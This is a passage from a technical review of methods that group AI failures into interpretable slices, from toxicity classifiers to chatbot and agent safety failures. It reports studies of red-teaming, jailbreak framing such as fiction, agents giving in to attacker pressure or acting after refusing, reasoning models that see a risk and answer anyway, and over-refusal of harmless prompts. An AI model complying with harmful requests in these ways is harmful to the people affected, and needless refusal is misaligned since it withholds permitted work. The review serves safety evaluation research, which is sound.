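Someone could use SemSlicer, the tool from Yang and colleagues, to collect all the toxic comments that defend marginalized groups and compare their detection rate with 61.2%. Until someone does this, the 25.2% applies only to the comments MCSD selected.

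MCSD also found a slice of false alarms. The classifier correctly labeled 90.9% of all non-toxic comments but only 60.8% of those in the slice. Accuracy was 91.0% in Spotlight's slice and 96.5% in PlaneSpot's, so neither was an error slice. Yu and colleagues do not describe the comments in MCSD's slice, so the reader cannot tell what kind of comment the classifier often wrongly flags.

### Earlier tests on text classifiers

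*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) had already tested slice discovery on text, including toxic comments. It introduced EDisa, which adapts Domino's mixture model to text classifiers. EDisa learns slices from labeled examples, then flags new examples that fall into the slices with low accuracy. The paper also introduced a benchmark that doesn't require planted slices and measures how many of the flagged examples the classifier got wrong.

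The researchers built three sets of comments from Jigsaw, a dataset for training toxicity classifiers, and tested several classifiers. For two of these classifiers, the table gives the share of flagged comments that were real errors. For comparison, it includes the comments each classifier was least confident about and a random selection.

| Comments about | Classifier | EDisa | Domino | Least confident | Random |
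|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | BERT | 65% | 70% | 50% | 43% |
| Race | BERT | 74% | 67% | 49% | 40% |
| Religion | BERT | 87% | 53% | 49% | 17% |
| Gender | ELECTRA | 33% | 31% | 44% | 12% |
| Race | ELECTRA | 44% | 36% | 45% | 16% |
| Religion | ELECTRA | 79% | 46% | 54% | 24% |

With BERT, EDisa found errors much more reliably than picking the least confident predictions did. But BERT was a poor classifier, mislabeling over 40% of randomly chosen comments about gender. With ELECTRA, which made far fewer errors, the confidence method worked better than EDisa for gender and slightly better for race. Hua and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA made too few errors for EDisa to learn from. They recommend a labeled set at least twice as large as the set to be searched.

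Reversing the classifier's answer on every flagged comment raised BERT's accuracy on comments about race by 11.7 points but lowered ELECTRA's on comments about gender by 4.2 points. Because there are only two possible answers, reversing them helps only if the classifier was wrong on more than half of the flagged comments.

Finding errors was easier than grouping them by a shared feature. In another test, the researchers mixed errors that shared a known feature, such as negation or a mention of Muslims, with random examples. On average across the datasets, EDisa's error slices contained 59% of the examples with the feature, but those examples made up only 19% of the slices. Domino did about as well, at 54% and 19%. A person reading such a slice would have to find the pattern among many unrelated examples. The benchmark's explanations also come from a fixed list of 38 features, so they can't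 describe a tactic or argument that isn't on the list.

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) uses language models to write the descriptions instead. It clusters all the labeled examples by meaning and keeps the clusters where the classifier makes more errors than usual. One language model describes each cluster. Another checks which examples inside and outside the cluster fit the description, and the first model uses the answers to revise it. This repeats until the description fits more than 80% of the cluster and less than 20% of the other examples, up to a limit of five rounds.

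DISCERN clusters examples by meaning alone, so a cluster contains both the classifier's errors and similar examples it got right. The cluster's error rate is therefore less likely to exaggerate the problem than it would be under a method that groups errors together.

But a description can pass the 80/20 rule even when most of the examples it fits are outside the cluster. In a dataset of 1,500 examples, a description of a 50-example cluster could pass by fitting 41 examples in the cluster and 289 outside it. Only 12% of the examples that fit the description would then come from the cluster, and the classifier might do well on the rest.

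Menon and Srivastava judged the descriptions mainly by how useful they were for retraining. They had a language model write 1,000 new training examples from the descriptions, then retrained a small classifier on them. The tasks were sorting questions by type, news stories by topic and tweets about COVID by sentiment, so none involved toxicity.

| Source of the new examples | Questions | News | Tweets |
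|---|---|---|---|
| No new examples | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Imitating examples from the cluster | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| First description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| Revised description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

Most of the improvement came from having more examples of the right kind. The revised descriptions added a few points for news and little elsewhere. When GPT-4, a stronger language model, wrote the descriptions, accuracy on news was 86.4% with the first description and 86.9% with the revised one. On questions, the first description did better. The checking loop may matter less when a better model writes the first description, at least for generating training data.

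In one study, 24 people read either a description of a cluster or some examples from it, then decided whether new texts belonged to it. Those with descriptions were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those with examples. The task was fairly demanding because the texts from outside the clusters were deliberately similar to those inside. But the study tested whether people could recognize a cluster, and a description could help with that without explaining why the classifier fails.

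### Asking a person which errors belong together

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* describes a method that learns a slice by asking a person whether individual comments belong to it. The researchers represented Jigsaw comments by the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, then trained a small classifier to predict which comments belong to the slice. After each round of answers, an algorithm chose the next comments to ask about. The most successful strategies chose those with the least certain predictions.

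The experiments used labels already in the dataset in place of a person's answers. A few hundred labels were enough to learn slices based on identity, such as "female" and "christian". Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments about women often share words, but the comments readers disagree with can be about almost anything. Grouping harmful requests by tactic could be difficult for the same reason.

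The paper's best result is on the difficult "disagree" slice. A small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504, or 2%. Other combinations did worse with more labels:

| Representation | Small classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Llama's activations | Linear classifier | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
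| Sparse features | Linear classifier | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The sparse features come from a second network that converts the activations into a long list of numbers, most of which are zero. These features made training more stable and less dependent on how the algorithm selected questions.

The 85.8% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many comments belong to the slice. If 80% of comments were outside it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate and find nothing. The table also gives the highest test accuracy each combination reached at any point during training, which favors combinations whose results vary a lot. A person using the method wouldn't have a labeled test set to decide when to stop.

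The experiments also assume that someone already knows which slice to look for and can recognize its members. They measure how quickly an algorithm learns to recognize comments that readers disagreed with, but not whether a toxicity classifier makes more mistakes on them.

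## Trials on language models' own failures

Unlike a toxicity classifier, which judges comments that people wrote, a chatbot writes its own replies. Each failure therefore consists of a prompt and a reply, and researchers can group failures by either one. They have tried both in studies from 2025 and 2026. Some of these studies concern unsafe replies, but the most thorough tests concern wrong answers to questions, where a judge can compare each answer with a known correct one.

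### Prompts that lead to unsafe replies

In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) searched for kinds of prompts that lead to unsafe replies. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 38,000 prompts and 145,000 replies from language models. Each row contains a prompt, two replies, and a label of safe or unsafe for each reply.

Their tool, Divisi, looks for rules over columns, as Slice Finder and SliceLine do. To make the columns, the researchers grouped related words from the prompts into clusters, kept 5,000 clusters, and recorded which ones appeared in each prompt. One cluster included "phishing", "ddos" and "botnet", and another included "any", "some" and "few".

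Even 100 columns with two values each allow more than 1.3 million rules with up to three conditions. Divisi therefore picks some rows at random and tests only rules that match at least one of them. It starts with single conditions, keeps the best ones and extends them. This search sampled 200 rows. A sample of that size has an 87% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of the data, no matter how large the dataset is. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the chance is only 18%, so Divisi could easily miss a rare kind of failure.

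Many of the worst groups involved specific crimes, such as money laundering and cyberattacks. One group included prompts about evading the authorities. Its rule required a word from the cluster "enforcement, personnel" and a word from "law, laws", and both replies were unsafe for 84% of the prompts that fit. The figure was 80% when the rule required only the first cluster and 52% when it required only the second, so the first cluster accounted for most of the effect. These group-wide failure rates cover all the prompts that fit a rule.

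Sivaraman and colleagues also measured how often one reply was safe and the other unsafe. This happened in 15.9% of all rows, 29% of those with requests for addresses, and over 38% of those that also contained "try" or "trying". The measure captures inconsistency, not danger. If each reply to a prompt has the same chance $p$ of being unsafe, and the two replies are independent, they differ with probability

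$$2p(1-p)$$

This is about 29% when $p$ is 17.5% or 82.5%, and zero if every reply is unsafe. A high value can still interest a developer, because it points to requests that sometimes get a safe reply. But if different models wrote the two replies, the value may reflect only a difference between the models.

Rules based on words miss many relevant prompts and can match irrelevant ones. A rule that finds requests for someone's address by looking for forms of "address" would miss "Where does she live now?" but match "write a speech that addresses crime." Such rules check only which words are present, so they ignore word order and can't recognize a tactic such as fictional framing unless it has its own vocabulary.

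"Trying" might belong to such a vocabulary, since it could be part of an excuse for the request. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest the word may make models more likely to avoid answering. But language models wrote the prompts to fit harm categories the dataset's creators had chosen, so the word may only reflect how those models phrase requests for addresses. Sivaraman's team also found this small combination by browsing a map of the data for interesting overlaps, which makes a chance result more likely. Many prompts with one safe and one unsafe reply fell outside all the groups the team had selected.

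### Unsafe actions by agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools as well as reply, so its unsafe behavior may unfold over many steps. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) examines 170 episodes in which agents running on 12 models behaved unsafely. For each one, the analysis identifies what triggered the failure, the first unsafe decision, the boundary the agent crossed, and what it should have done instead. It then assigns a main cause:

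| Main cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Weak reasoning about who has authority | 48 |
| Giving in to pressure from an attacker | 40 |
| Misinterpreting the context | 29 |
| Not thinking through the consequences | 26 |
| Other | 27 |

These categories are closer to causes than Divisi's word rules, but they can overlap. For example, an agent that mistakes a stranger for its manager has both misinterpreted the context and reasoned badly about authority. A different person or model could therefore sort the same failures differently and get different counts. The counts also cover only failures, so they don't measure how often agents resist an attacker's pressure.

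*Mind the GAP* (2026) instead chose four categories in advance, based on how agents respond when they fail. A keyword program sorted 511 cases in which an agent refused in its text but carried out the action anyway. In 62% of them, the agent acknowledged the risk and then acted, and in 26% it only hedged. Fixed categories make it easy to compare models. Claude acknowledged the risk first in 87% of all its failures, while DeepSeek complied without any resistance in 39% of its own. But a fixed list can't reveal a fifth kind of failure, and these four categories don't identify which requests lead to failures.

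Another option is to embed the replies. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) generated 1,024 replies to each of several prompts. Safe and unsafe replies tended to lie in different regions of the embedding space. For one model, the separation was clear on two prompts and weaker on a third. Embedding replies could therefore capture differences that embedding prompts can't, since all replies to a prompt share the same prompt embedding. However, the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can exaggerate clusters, and it doesn't show whether the unsafe replies divide further into useful kinds.

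### Recovering known weaknesses

Questions labeled by topic or skill allow a stricter test. In work on accuracy rather than safety, Stringham and colleagues first checked whether language models have weaknesses worth describing, then used such labels to rate IntegrAI, D5 and other methods.

Besides the error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones), they measured each group's coverage:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

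Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. It gets 40 of the 60 geometry questions wrong, so geometry has a coverage of 20% (40 of the 200 errors) and an error ratio of 2 (40 wrong to 20 right). Another group, "questions that need reasoning", contains 190 wrong answers and 710 right ones, so its coverage is 95% but its error ratio is only 0.27. Geometry is the better warning, because the model usually gets the questions in the broader group right.

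A group of questions counts as a weakness if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means that the model got at least one in three wrong. This standard is absolute, so a group can meet it without being an error slice. GPT-3.5 met it in all five math subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The model was weak at math in general, and at least one of the five subjects must have been no worse than its average for math.

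The results for MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school math problems covering 49 skills, are closer to what slice discovery is meant to find. GPT-3.5 had five weak skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a warning about that skill would not cover almost 90% of its errors.

Stringham and colleagues then hid the labels and compared four methods. The first prompts a model directly with all the wrong answers. The second, D5, contrasts wrong answers with right ones, and the third, IntegrAI, revises cluster descriptions using counterexamples. The fourth uses mapper graphs, a tool from topology, to divide the embeddings into small clusters that can overlap and to link clusters that share members. GPT-4o then describes the most important clusters.

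The last method merges linked clusters if doing so raises the product of coverage and error ratio. For a model with 200 errors, a cluster of 10 wrong answers and 5 right ones scores 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. A linked cluster of 12 wrong and 8 right scores 0.06 × 1.5 = 0.09. If the two together contain 20 wrong and 12 right answers, the merged cluster scores 0.10 × 1.67 = 0.17, so the method merges them.

The scores below are match ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over the known weaknesses. The paper calls these averages "recall", though that word usually means the share of true items a method finds. Stringham and colleagues read some of the descriptions themselves and judged that those rated 4 were generally detailed enough, while those rated 3 often left out something important.

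| Data and model | Known weaknesses | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
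| MMLU math, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Only two of the 27 average scores reach 4, both for MMLU math, and most of the others are close to 3. All five math subjects counted as weaknesses, so a method could have scored well there by listing the topics of the questions, without working out where the model did badly.

Direct prompting, the simplest method, scored best in four of the seven rows and tied for best in a fifth. Mapper graphs scored best in the other two rows but worst on MMLU health. Also giving the methods the model's written reasoning had mixed effects. It raised direct prompting's score for GPT-4o from 3.00 to 3.67 but lowered D5's for Claude 3 Opus from 3.33 to 2.42. Where scores fell, the descriptions more often mentioned how many steps a problem needed and less often what it was about.

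That change lowers the score because the known weaknesses are all topics or skills. A method would get little credit for correctly finding that a model fails on problems with many steps. The test is therefore fairest to methods meant to find which subjects a model is bad at.

### Two verdicts on teaching people the patterns

Mozannar and colleagues, who developed IntegrAI, taught people descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. They measured how many MMLU questions a person and the model answered correctly as a team, and found no improvement. Stringham and colleagues reused the descriptions and questions but measured whether people could tell when the model was likely to be wrong. On that measure, people improved by an average of 0.88 standard deviations, a large and statistically significant gain.

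The two measures can disagree because a person can know that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose someone learns to distrust a model on ten four-option questions that it gets wrong, but doesn't know any of the answers. The person anticipates all ten failures, but guessing yields only 2.5 correct answers on average. If the person also starts to distrust the model on a few questions that it gets right, the team's accuracy may not rise at all.

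The descriptions may not explain the whole gain. Stringham and colleagues included questions that matched none of the failure patterns they taught, and accuracy rose on those too, from 0% to 63%. Practice and a general change in how much people trusted the model may both have contributed.

### Contrasting failures with nearby successes

D5 compares all of a model's wrong answers with all of its right ones, and the two sets may differ in many ways unrelated to the errors. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower comparison. Its system, ProbeLLM, also tests accuracy. It writes new questions, finds or checks the answers with web searches and Python code, and gives the questions to the model under test.

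ProbeLLM arranges its questions in a tree. At each step it either explores a new topic or writes a variation on an earlier question. It chooses which question to build on by adding the share of attempts that produced a failure to a bonus for questions with few attempts:

$$\frac{\text{failures}}{\text{attempts}}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{attempts from the parent question})}{\text{attempts}}}$$

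With $\beta=1$ and a parent question with 20 attempts, a branch with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. A branch with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72, so ProbeLLM tries the second branch next. Because the search steers toward failures, it produces higher error rates than a model would have in ordinary use.

ProbeLLM then groups the failures. For each failure, GPT-5.2 describes how the tested model's answer differs from the correct one, and ProbeLLM embeds the question together with this description. Two questions on the same topic can therefore land in different groups if the model went wrong in different ways. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups failures in dense regions and leaves isolated ones unclustered.

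ProbeLLM has a language model describe each cluster of failures after seeing a few typical ones from the cluster's center and some from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. Suppose a model miscounts the days from February 27 to March 3, 2024, but answers correctly for 2023. Someone who saw only the failure might describe the problem as "counting days between dates", but the pair suggests that the problem is leap years. For the smallest clusters, ProbeLLM shows the language model only the failures.

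Huang and colleagues leave open-ended replies to future work because their method relies on questions with known answers. Researchers could adapt the method to safety failures by pairing each case of harmful compliance with a similar harmful prompt that the model refused.

ProbeLLM tested 12 models on 500 questions each, starting from five existing benchmarks. Error rates on a benchmark ranged from 31% to 90%. For Llama-3.1-8B, ProbeLLM found 19 clusters averaging about 13 failures each, while the existing benchmarks produced 4 clusters averaging 60.

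Models with higher error rates also had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86). The researchers interpret this as a sign that weaker models fail in more diverse ways, but a simpler explanation is that weaker models had more failures to cluster. Llama-3.1-8B got about 400 of its 500 questions wrong and had 19 clusters, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got about 209 wrong and had 10, so both had about 21 failures per cluster.

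Many failures didn't fit into any cluster. Huang and colleagues report this share for five models, and it ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who read only the descriptions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clusters would miss about half of its failures.

Five annotators checked the results. They picked the odd one out 93% of the time when shown four failures from one cluster and one from another. They also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples, specificity and usefulness. But the user study with images showed that coherent groups can lead to false descriptions. A more direct test would be to write new questions that fit each description, without steering toward failures, and measure how often the model gets them wrong.

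Huang and colleagues also found that deeper searches uncovered more failures on four of the five benchmarks, and that the method still worked when other language models wrote the questions. They tried 25 combinations of two clustering settings on four models. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination did so under 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the model. The main groups are therefore fairly stable, but many individual failures move. None of these experiments removed the nearby successes, so they don't show how much comparing failures with those successes improves the descriptions.

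### Choosing the number of categories

HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters itself, though the user influences it by setting a minimum cluster size. With k-means, researchers have to choose the number. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to make this choice in *The Collaboration Tax*, which studies failures of coordination rather than safety. To investigate why two language models often do worse together than one does alone, they gave each of two copies of a model half of the information about a puzzle, such as a maze, and had the copies exchange messages to solve it.

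Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations about puzzles, without giving it a list of possible failures to choose from. They then clustered the descriptions by their words and word pairs, giving more weight to distinctive ones. The 32 types of puzzle belonged to three families: spatial, relational, and puzzles with constraints, such as scheduling meetings. The researchers settled on 16 clusters, the smallest number at which each cluster had one dominant family. They report that further splits only divided failures within a type of task and revealed no new mechanisms.

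Other researchers could easily apply this rule, but it assumes that failures on different families belong in separate clusters. Suppose models accept a partner's wrong answer without checking it, both in mazes and in scheduling puzzles. A cluster containing both failures would describe a single problem, but under the rule it would be a reason to keep splitting.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) involved a similar choice, although it grouped the risk categories of existing safety datasets rather than failures. It looked for settings that left few categories unassigned and produced interpretable groups consistent with existing taxonomies. Matching them makes results easier to compare but favors categories that people already know.

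The best number of categories also depends on who will use them. Stringham and colleagues point out that a user would have to remember one weak math skill for GPT-4o and five for GPT-3.5. Developers can handle a longer list, and it makes sense for them to stop splitting a category when the two resulting groups would need the same fix.

### Task or cause

The 16 themes follow the puzzles closely, each coming most often from a different one. The theme "failed to verify triangle existence" came mainly from a puzzle about counting triangles, and "confirmed incorrect paths without checking" came mainly from one about sums in a tree. In both, the models accepted an answer without working it out again. The clustering probably separated them because one set of descriptions mentions triangles and the other mentions paths. Sun and colleagues also told the language model that named the themes to avoid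 general words such as "share" and "communicate", which encouraged names specific to each puzzle.

To get from tasks to causes, the researchers sorted the themes by hand into four stages of a conversation, using an existing theory of how people reach a shared understanding. They then added an instruction for each stage to the models' prompt. With all four instructions, the pairs closed 38% of the gap between their score and that of a single model with all the information. The team also removed one instruction at a time:

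| Stage | Descriptions, out of 700 | Share of the gap closed without this instruction |
|---|---|---|
| State only facts that one of the two halves supports | 280 | 28% |
| Ask the partner for missing facts | 81 | 18% |
| Combine both halves before deciding | 234 | 36% |
| Work out the answer again before accepting it | 105 | 10% |

A third of the descriptions concerned a failure to combine the two halves, but removing the instruction to combine them made almost no difference. Removing the instruction to rework the answer made the most difference, although only 15% of the descriptions fell under that stage. The estimates are uncertain by 13 to 15 points either way, so the exact order could change. Still, a category's share of the failures was a poor guide to how much an instruction addressing it would help the pairs.

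A single label per failure also hides some of the causes. When a language model judged every conversation on all four stages, 67% of the failed conversations had broken down at two or more of them.

Embeddings can also reflect the task more than the cause of a failure. ProbeLLM embeds a description of each error to avoid grouping by topic, yet one of its clusters for GPT-5.2 is about hyperfine splitting, a specialized topic in spectroscopy. In work on safety, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) studied harmless prompts that a language model refused. In the model's internal activations, these prompts were spread among the clusters for their tasks rather than gathered near the harmful prompts it refused. Clustering the activations would therefore probably produce a list of tasks. That might be reasonable here, because the paper concludes that over-refusal depends on the task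 and found no single direction in the activations that accounts for it.

Distinguishing the task a model fails at from the cause of the failure takes an experiment. Gupta and colleagues, who sorted robot failures from video, warn that language models can write plausible but incorrect explanations, and suggest causal tests as future work. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) ran such tests on wrong answers to math, logic and programming problems. A language model compares failed solutions with correct ones and proposes conditions that may cause the errors. The method then adds these conditions to problems the model had solved, removes them from problems it had failed, and checks whether the results change.

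Several conditions can act together, so Yang uses Shapley values, which average the effect of a condition over every combination of the others. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% with neither of two conditions, 40% with only A, 20% with only B, and 70% with both. Adding A raises the error rate by 30 points without B and by 50 points with it, so A's value is 40 points. B's value is 20 points, the average of 10 and 30. The number of combinations doubles with each added condition and reaches 32 with five, which limits how many conditions the method can handle.

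In one group of programming problems, the most influential condition, with a value of 0.27, was a variable that the program updates unconditionally inside a loop. In a group of basic math problems, it was calculating an area, with a value of 0.37. The second result is harder to interpret because adding an area calculation can also make a problem longer. A fair comparison would add a different calculation of the same length.

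Yang repeated the analysis on random subsets of 5 to 40 problems. The lists of five conditions usually shared three or four, and sometimes all five. The rankings agreed much less, with average correlations between 0 and 0.71. A developer could therefore be somewhat confident about which conditions matter but less confident about which to fix first.

A researcher could run the same kind of test on the request for a thriller scene about making a poison. They would rewrite direct questions the model refused as fiction, and fictional requests the model answered as direct questions. If the model began to comply with the first set and refuse the second, the fictional framing would be part of the cause. If neither changed, the failures would just happen to share that framing.

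## Assumptions from image classification that safety data may break

Researchers designed slice discovery for datasets in which every photo has a correct label and gets one prediction. The photos are supposed to resemble those the classifier will process in use, and the classifier mislabels enough of them for the errors to form groups. Data on language models' safety failures often differ in all these ways. Researchers have measured many of the differences, but mostly without running slice discovery on the same data, so their effect on slice discovery is largely inferred.

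### A correct label for every example

Domino treats every disagreement between a prediction and its label as an error by the classifier. With a chatbot, a judge decides which replies count as failures. Random mistakes by the judge would make the slices less distinct. Systematic mistakes are worse, as in the earlier example of a judge that often mistakes safe Zulu replies for unsafe ones.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. One of the researchers also labeled all the replies. By that person's labels, 4.2% of Llama 2's replies and 5.0% of Llama 3's were harmful, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges made very different mistakes on Llama 3's 520 replies:

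| Judge | Replies flagged | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 10 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 40 | 6 | 34 | 20 |

Of the 34 replies that OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. This judge scores the reply without the prompt, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A slice discovery method that relied on it would probably report weapon requests as an error slice, although the model had refused nearly all of them. With the HarmBench classifier, by contrast, misinformation might never appear as an error slice, because 14 of the 16 harmful replies it missed were responses to requests for misinformation.

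Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged the story as violent, and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

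Judges are even less accurate on replies to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. The cases were difficult because another judge had already flagged every reply as harmful. The four judges would probably do better on a normal mix that included many plain refusals.

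Taking a vote among judges may not help, because judges can share a weakness. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests but were usually wrong about them. All seven judges in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) missed most of the unsafe replies written as acrostics. Accuracy also depends on the topic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges were poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. A judge can also make mostly one kind of error. One judge in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, missed at least 14 violations for every false alarm when its instructions contained no examples.

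Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how a judge's errors change a measured failure rate:

$$\text{measured rate}=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, $t$ is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that two equally safe models can get different scores. It also applies to two groups of prompts. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the prompts in each group, and the judge catches 90% of the failures in both. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe replies in one group and 6% in the other, the measured rates are 2.8% and 7.7%. The second group looks like an error slice only because the judge wrongly flags more of its safe replies.

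To correct for this, people can label a random sample of replies from each candidate slice, including replies that the judge called safe. The sample gives estimates of $t$ and $f$, from which researchers can calculate the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{t-f}$$

For the second group, this gives 2%. But if the sample estimate of $f$ had been 5% instead of 6%, the result would have been 3.2%, so the sample has to be fairly large. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. People then need to label only flagged replies, but the correction ignores the failures that the judge missed. The paper also suggests testing models only on requests that judges handle well. This could make comparisons between models more reliable, but a search for unknown kinds of failure would miss the kinds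 that are hardest to judge.

The labels on the prompts can be wrong too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of "harmful" prompts, including ten about political activities. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. The study that introduced the prompts had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A slice of "political requests" found in such data would mostly reflect how someone labeled the prompts. Checking the prompts in a slice against the policy would quickly reveal this.

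### A sample that resembles ordinary use

Red teamers choose prompts that they expect to make a model fail. Image collections are also imperfect samples of what a classifier will see, but their creators don't usually pick photos because a particular classifier gets them wrong. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, includes a contest from November 2026 in which 4,508 people tried to make models misbehave. They succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. None of these rates estimates how often an ordinary user would get a harmful reply.

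The size of a slice is also hard to interpret in data like these. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. If one person found a wording that worked and used it 2,000 times, a clustering algorithm could return that wording as one of the largest slices. Researchers could limit this by counting how many people found each kind of failure, or by capping the number of prompts from each person.

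The mix of prompts affects which groups qualify as error slices, because the definition compares a group with the rest of the data. Suppose a model fails on 5% of medical requests and 1% of everything else. If red teamers add thousands of difficult prompts about hacking, the failure rate outside the medical group might rise to 8%. Medical requests would then no longer be an error slice, even though the model still fails on 5% of them.

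Red teamers also look for new weaknesses once developers fix the old ones, so a category can shrink because the model improved or because people stopped testing it. Some automated methods adapt to the judge by generating up to 10,000 replies to one request and keeping those the judge rates most harmful, which tends to collect the judge's false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for these false alarms in one comparison, and the method that had seemed most successful became the least successful.

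Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is meaningful only as an estimate for a stated population of prompts, but that red teaming can still be valuable as an "existence proof" that a failure is possible. By the same reasoning, a slice found in red-team data can show that a kind of failure exists, but measuring how common it is requires a different sample. Researchers could find categories in red-team data and then measure how often each one occurs in a collection of real conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behavior, draws on one such collection, WildChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT.

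The two samples can lead to different priorities. A model might fail on 30% of thriller scenes about poison and 2% of questions about drug doses. If one in a million conversations involves such a scene and one in a thousand involves a dose question, 100 million conversations would contain 30 failures on thriller scenes and 2,000 on dose questions. Developers would still have to weigh how much harm each failure could do.

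### Similar inputs that fail for the same reason

Clustering helps find causes only if nearby examples tend to fail for the same reason. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) found that a model may refuse a harmful request in one form and answer an equivalent request in another. An embedding that captures meaning and little else would place the two requests close together, although the model treats them differently.

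Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 requests on one topic. The model fails on 9 of the 900 plainly worded requests and on 41 of the 100 written in some other form. A method that clusters by meaning would report a topic with a 5% failure rate. A developer might respond by adding more refusals of plainly worded requests on that topic to the training data, although the failure rate on those requests is already 1%. Raising Domino's exponent $\gamma$ would group the 50 failures together, but the caption would probably still name the topic if the embedding barely encodes form.

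One way around this is to record each prompt's language, length and format in columns and search those columns with rules, as SliceLine does. This finds only the forms that someone thought to record. Researchers could also have a language model rewrite every prompt as a plain English request, embed both versions, and cluster the differences between the embeddings, which should mostly reflect form. This idea is speculative and untested, and it would depend on the model preserving each prompt's meaning.

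Researchers can test whether a suspected form causes failures by rewriting requests, as with the thriller scene. Suppose they write each of 500 requests in both the suspected form and a plain form, and the model fails only on the suspected form in 30 pairs, only on the plain form in 6, and gives the same result for both forms in the rest. If form made no difference, the failure in each of the 36 mismatched pairs would be equally likely to occur in either form, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 trials.

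Two failures can also have different causes even when the prompts and replies look alike. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models 2,000 prompts, then used one language model to find unsafe answers and another to check whether the reasoning had identified the risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the reasoning had identified the risk and the model answered anyway. In the rest, the model never identified the request as harmful.

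Mao and colleagues then sorted the cases in which the model had recognized the risk. In 57–59% of them, depending on the model, it reasoned that a warning was enough to make the answer acceptable. In 37–41%, it reinterpreted the request as harmless, for example by supposing the user might be a student. The rest involved faulty logic. These failures seem to need different training from failures to notice harm, but the two kinds of failure can't be distinguished using embeddings of the prompts.

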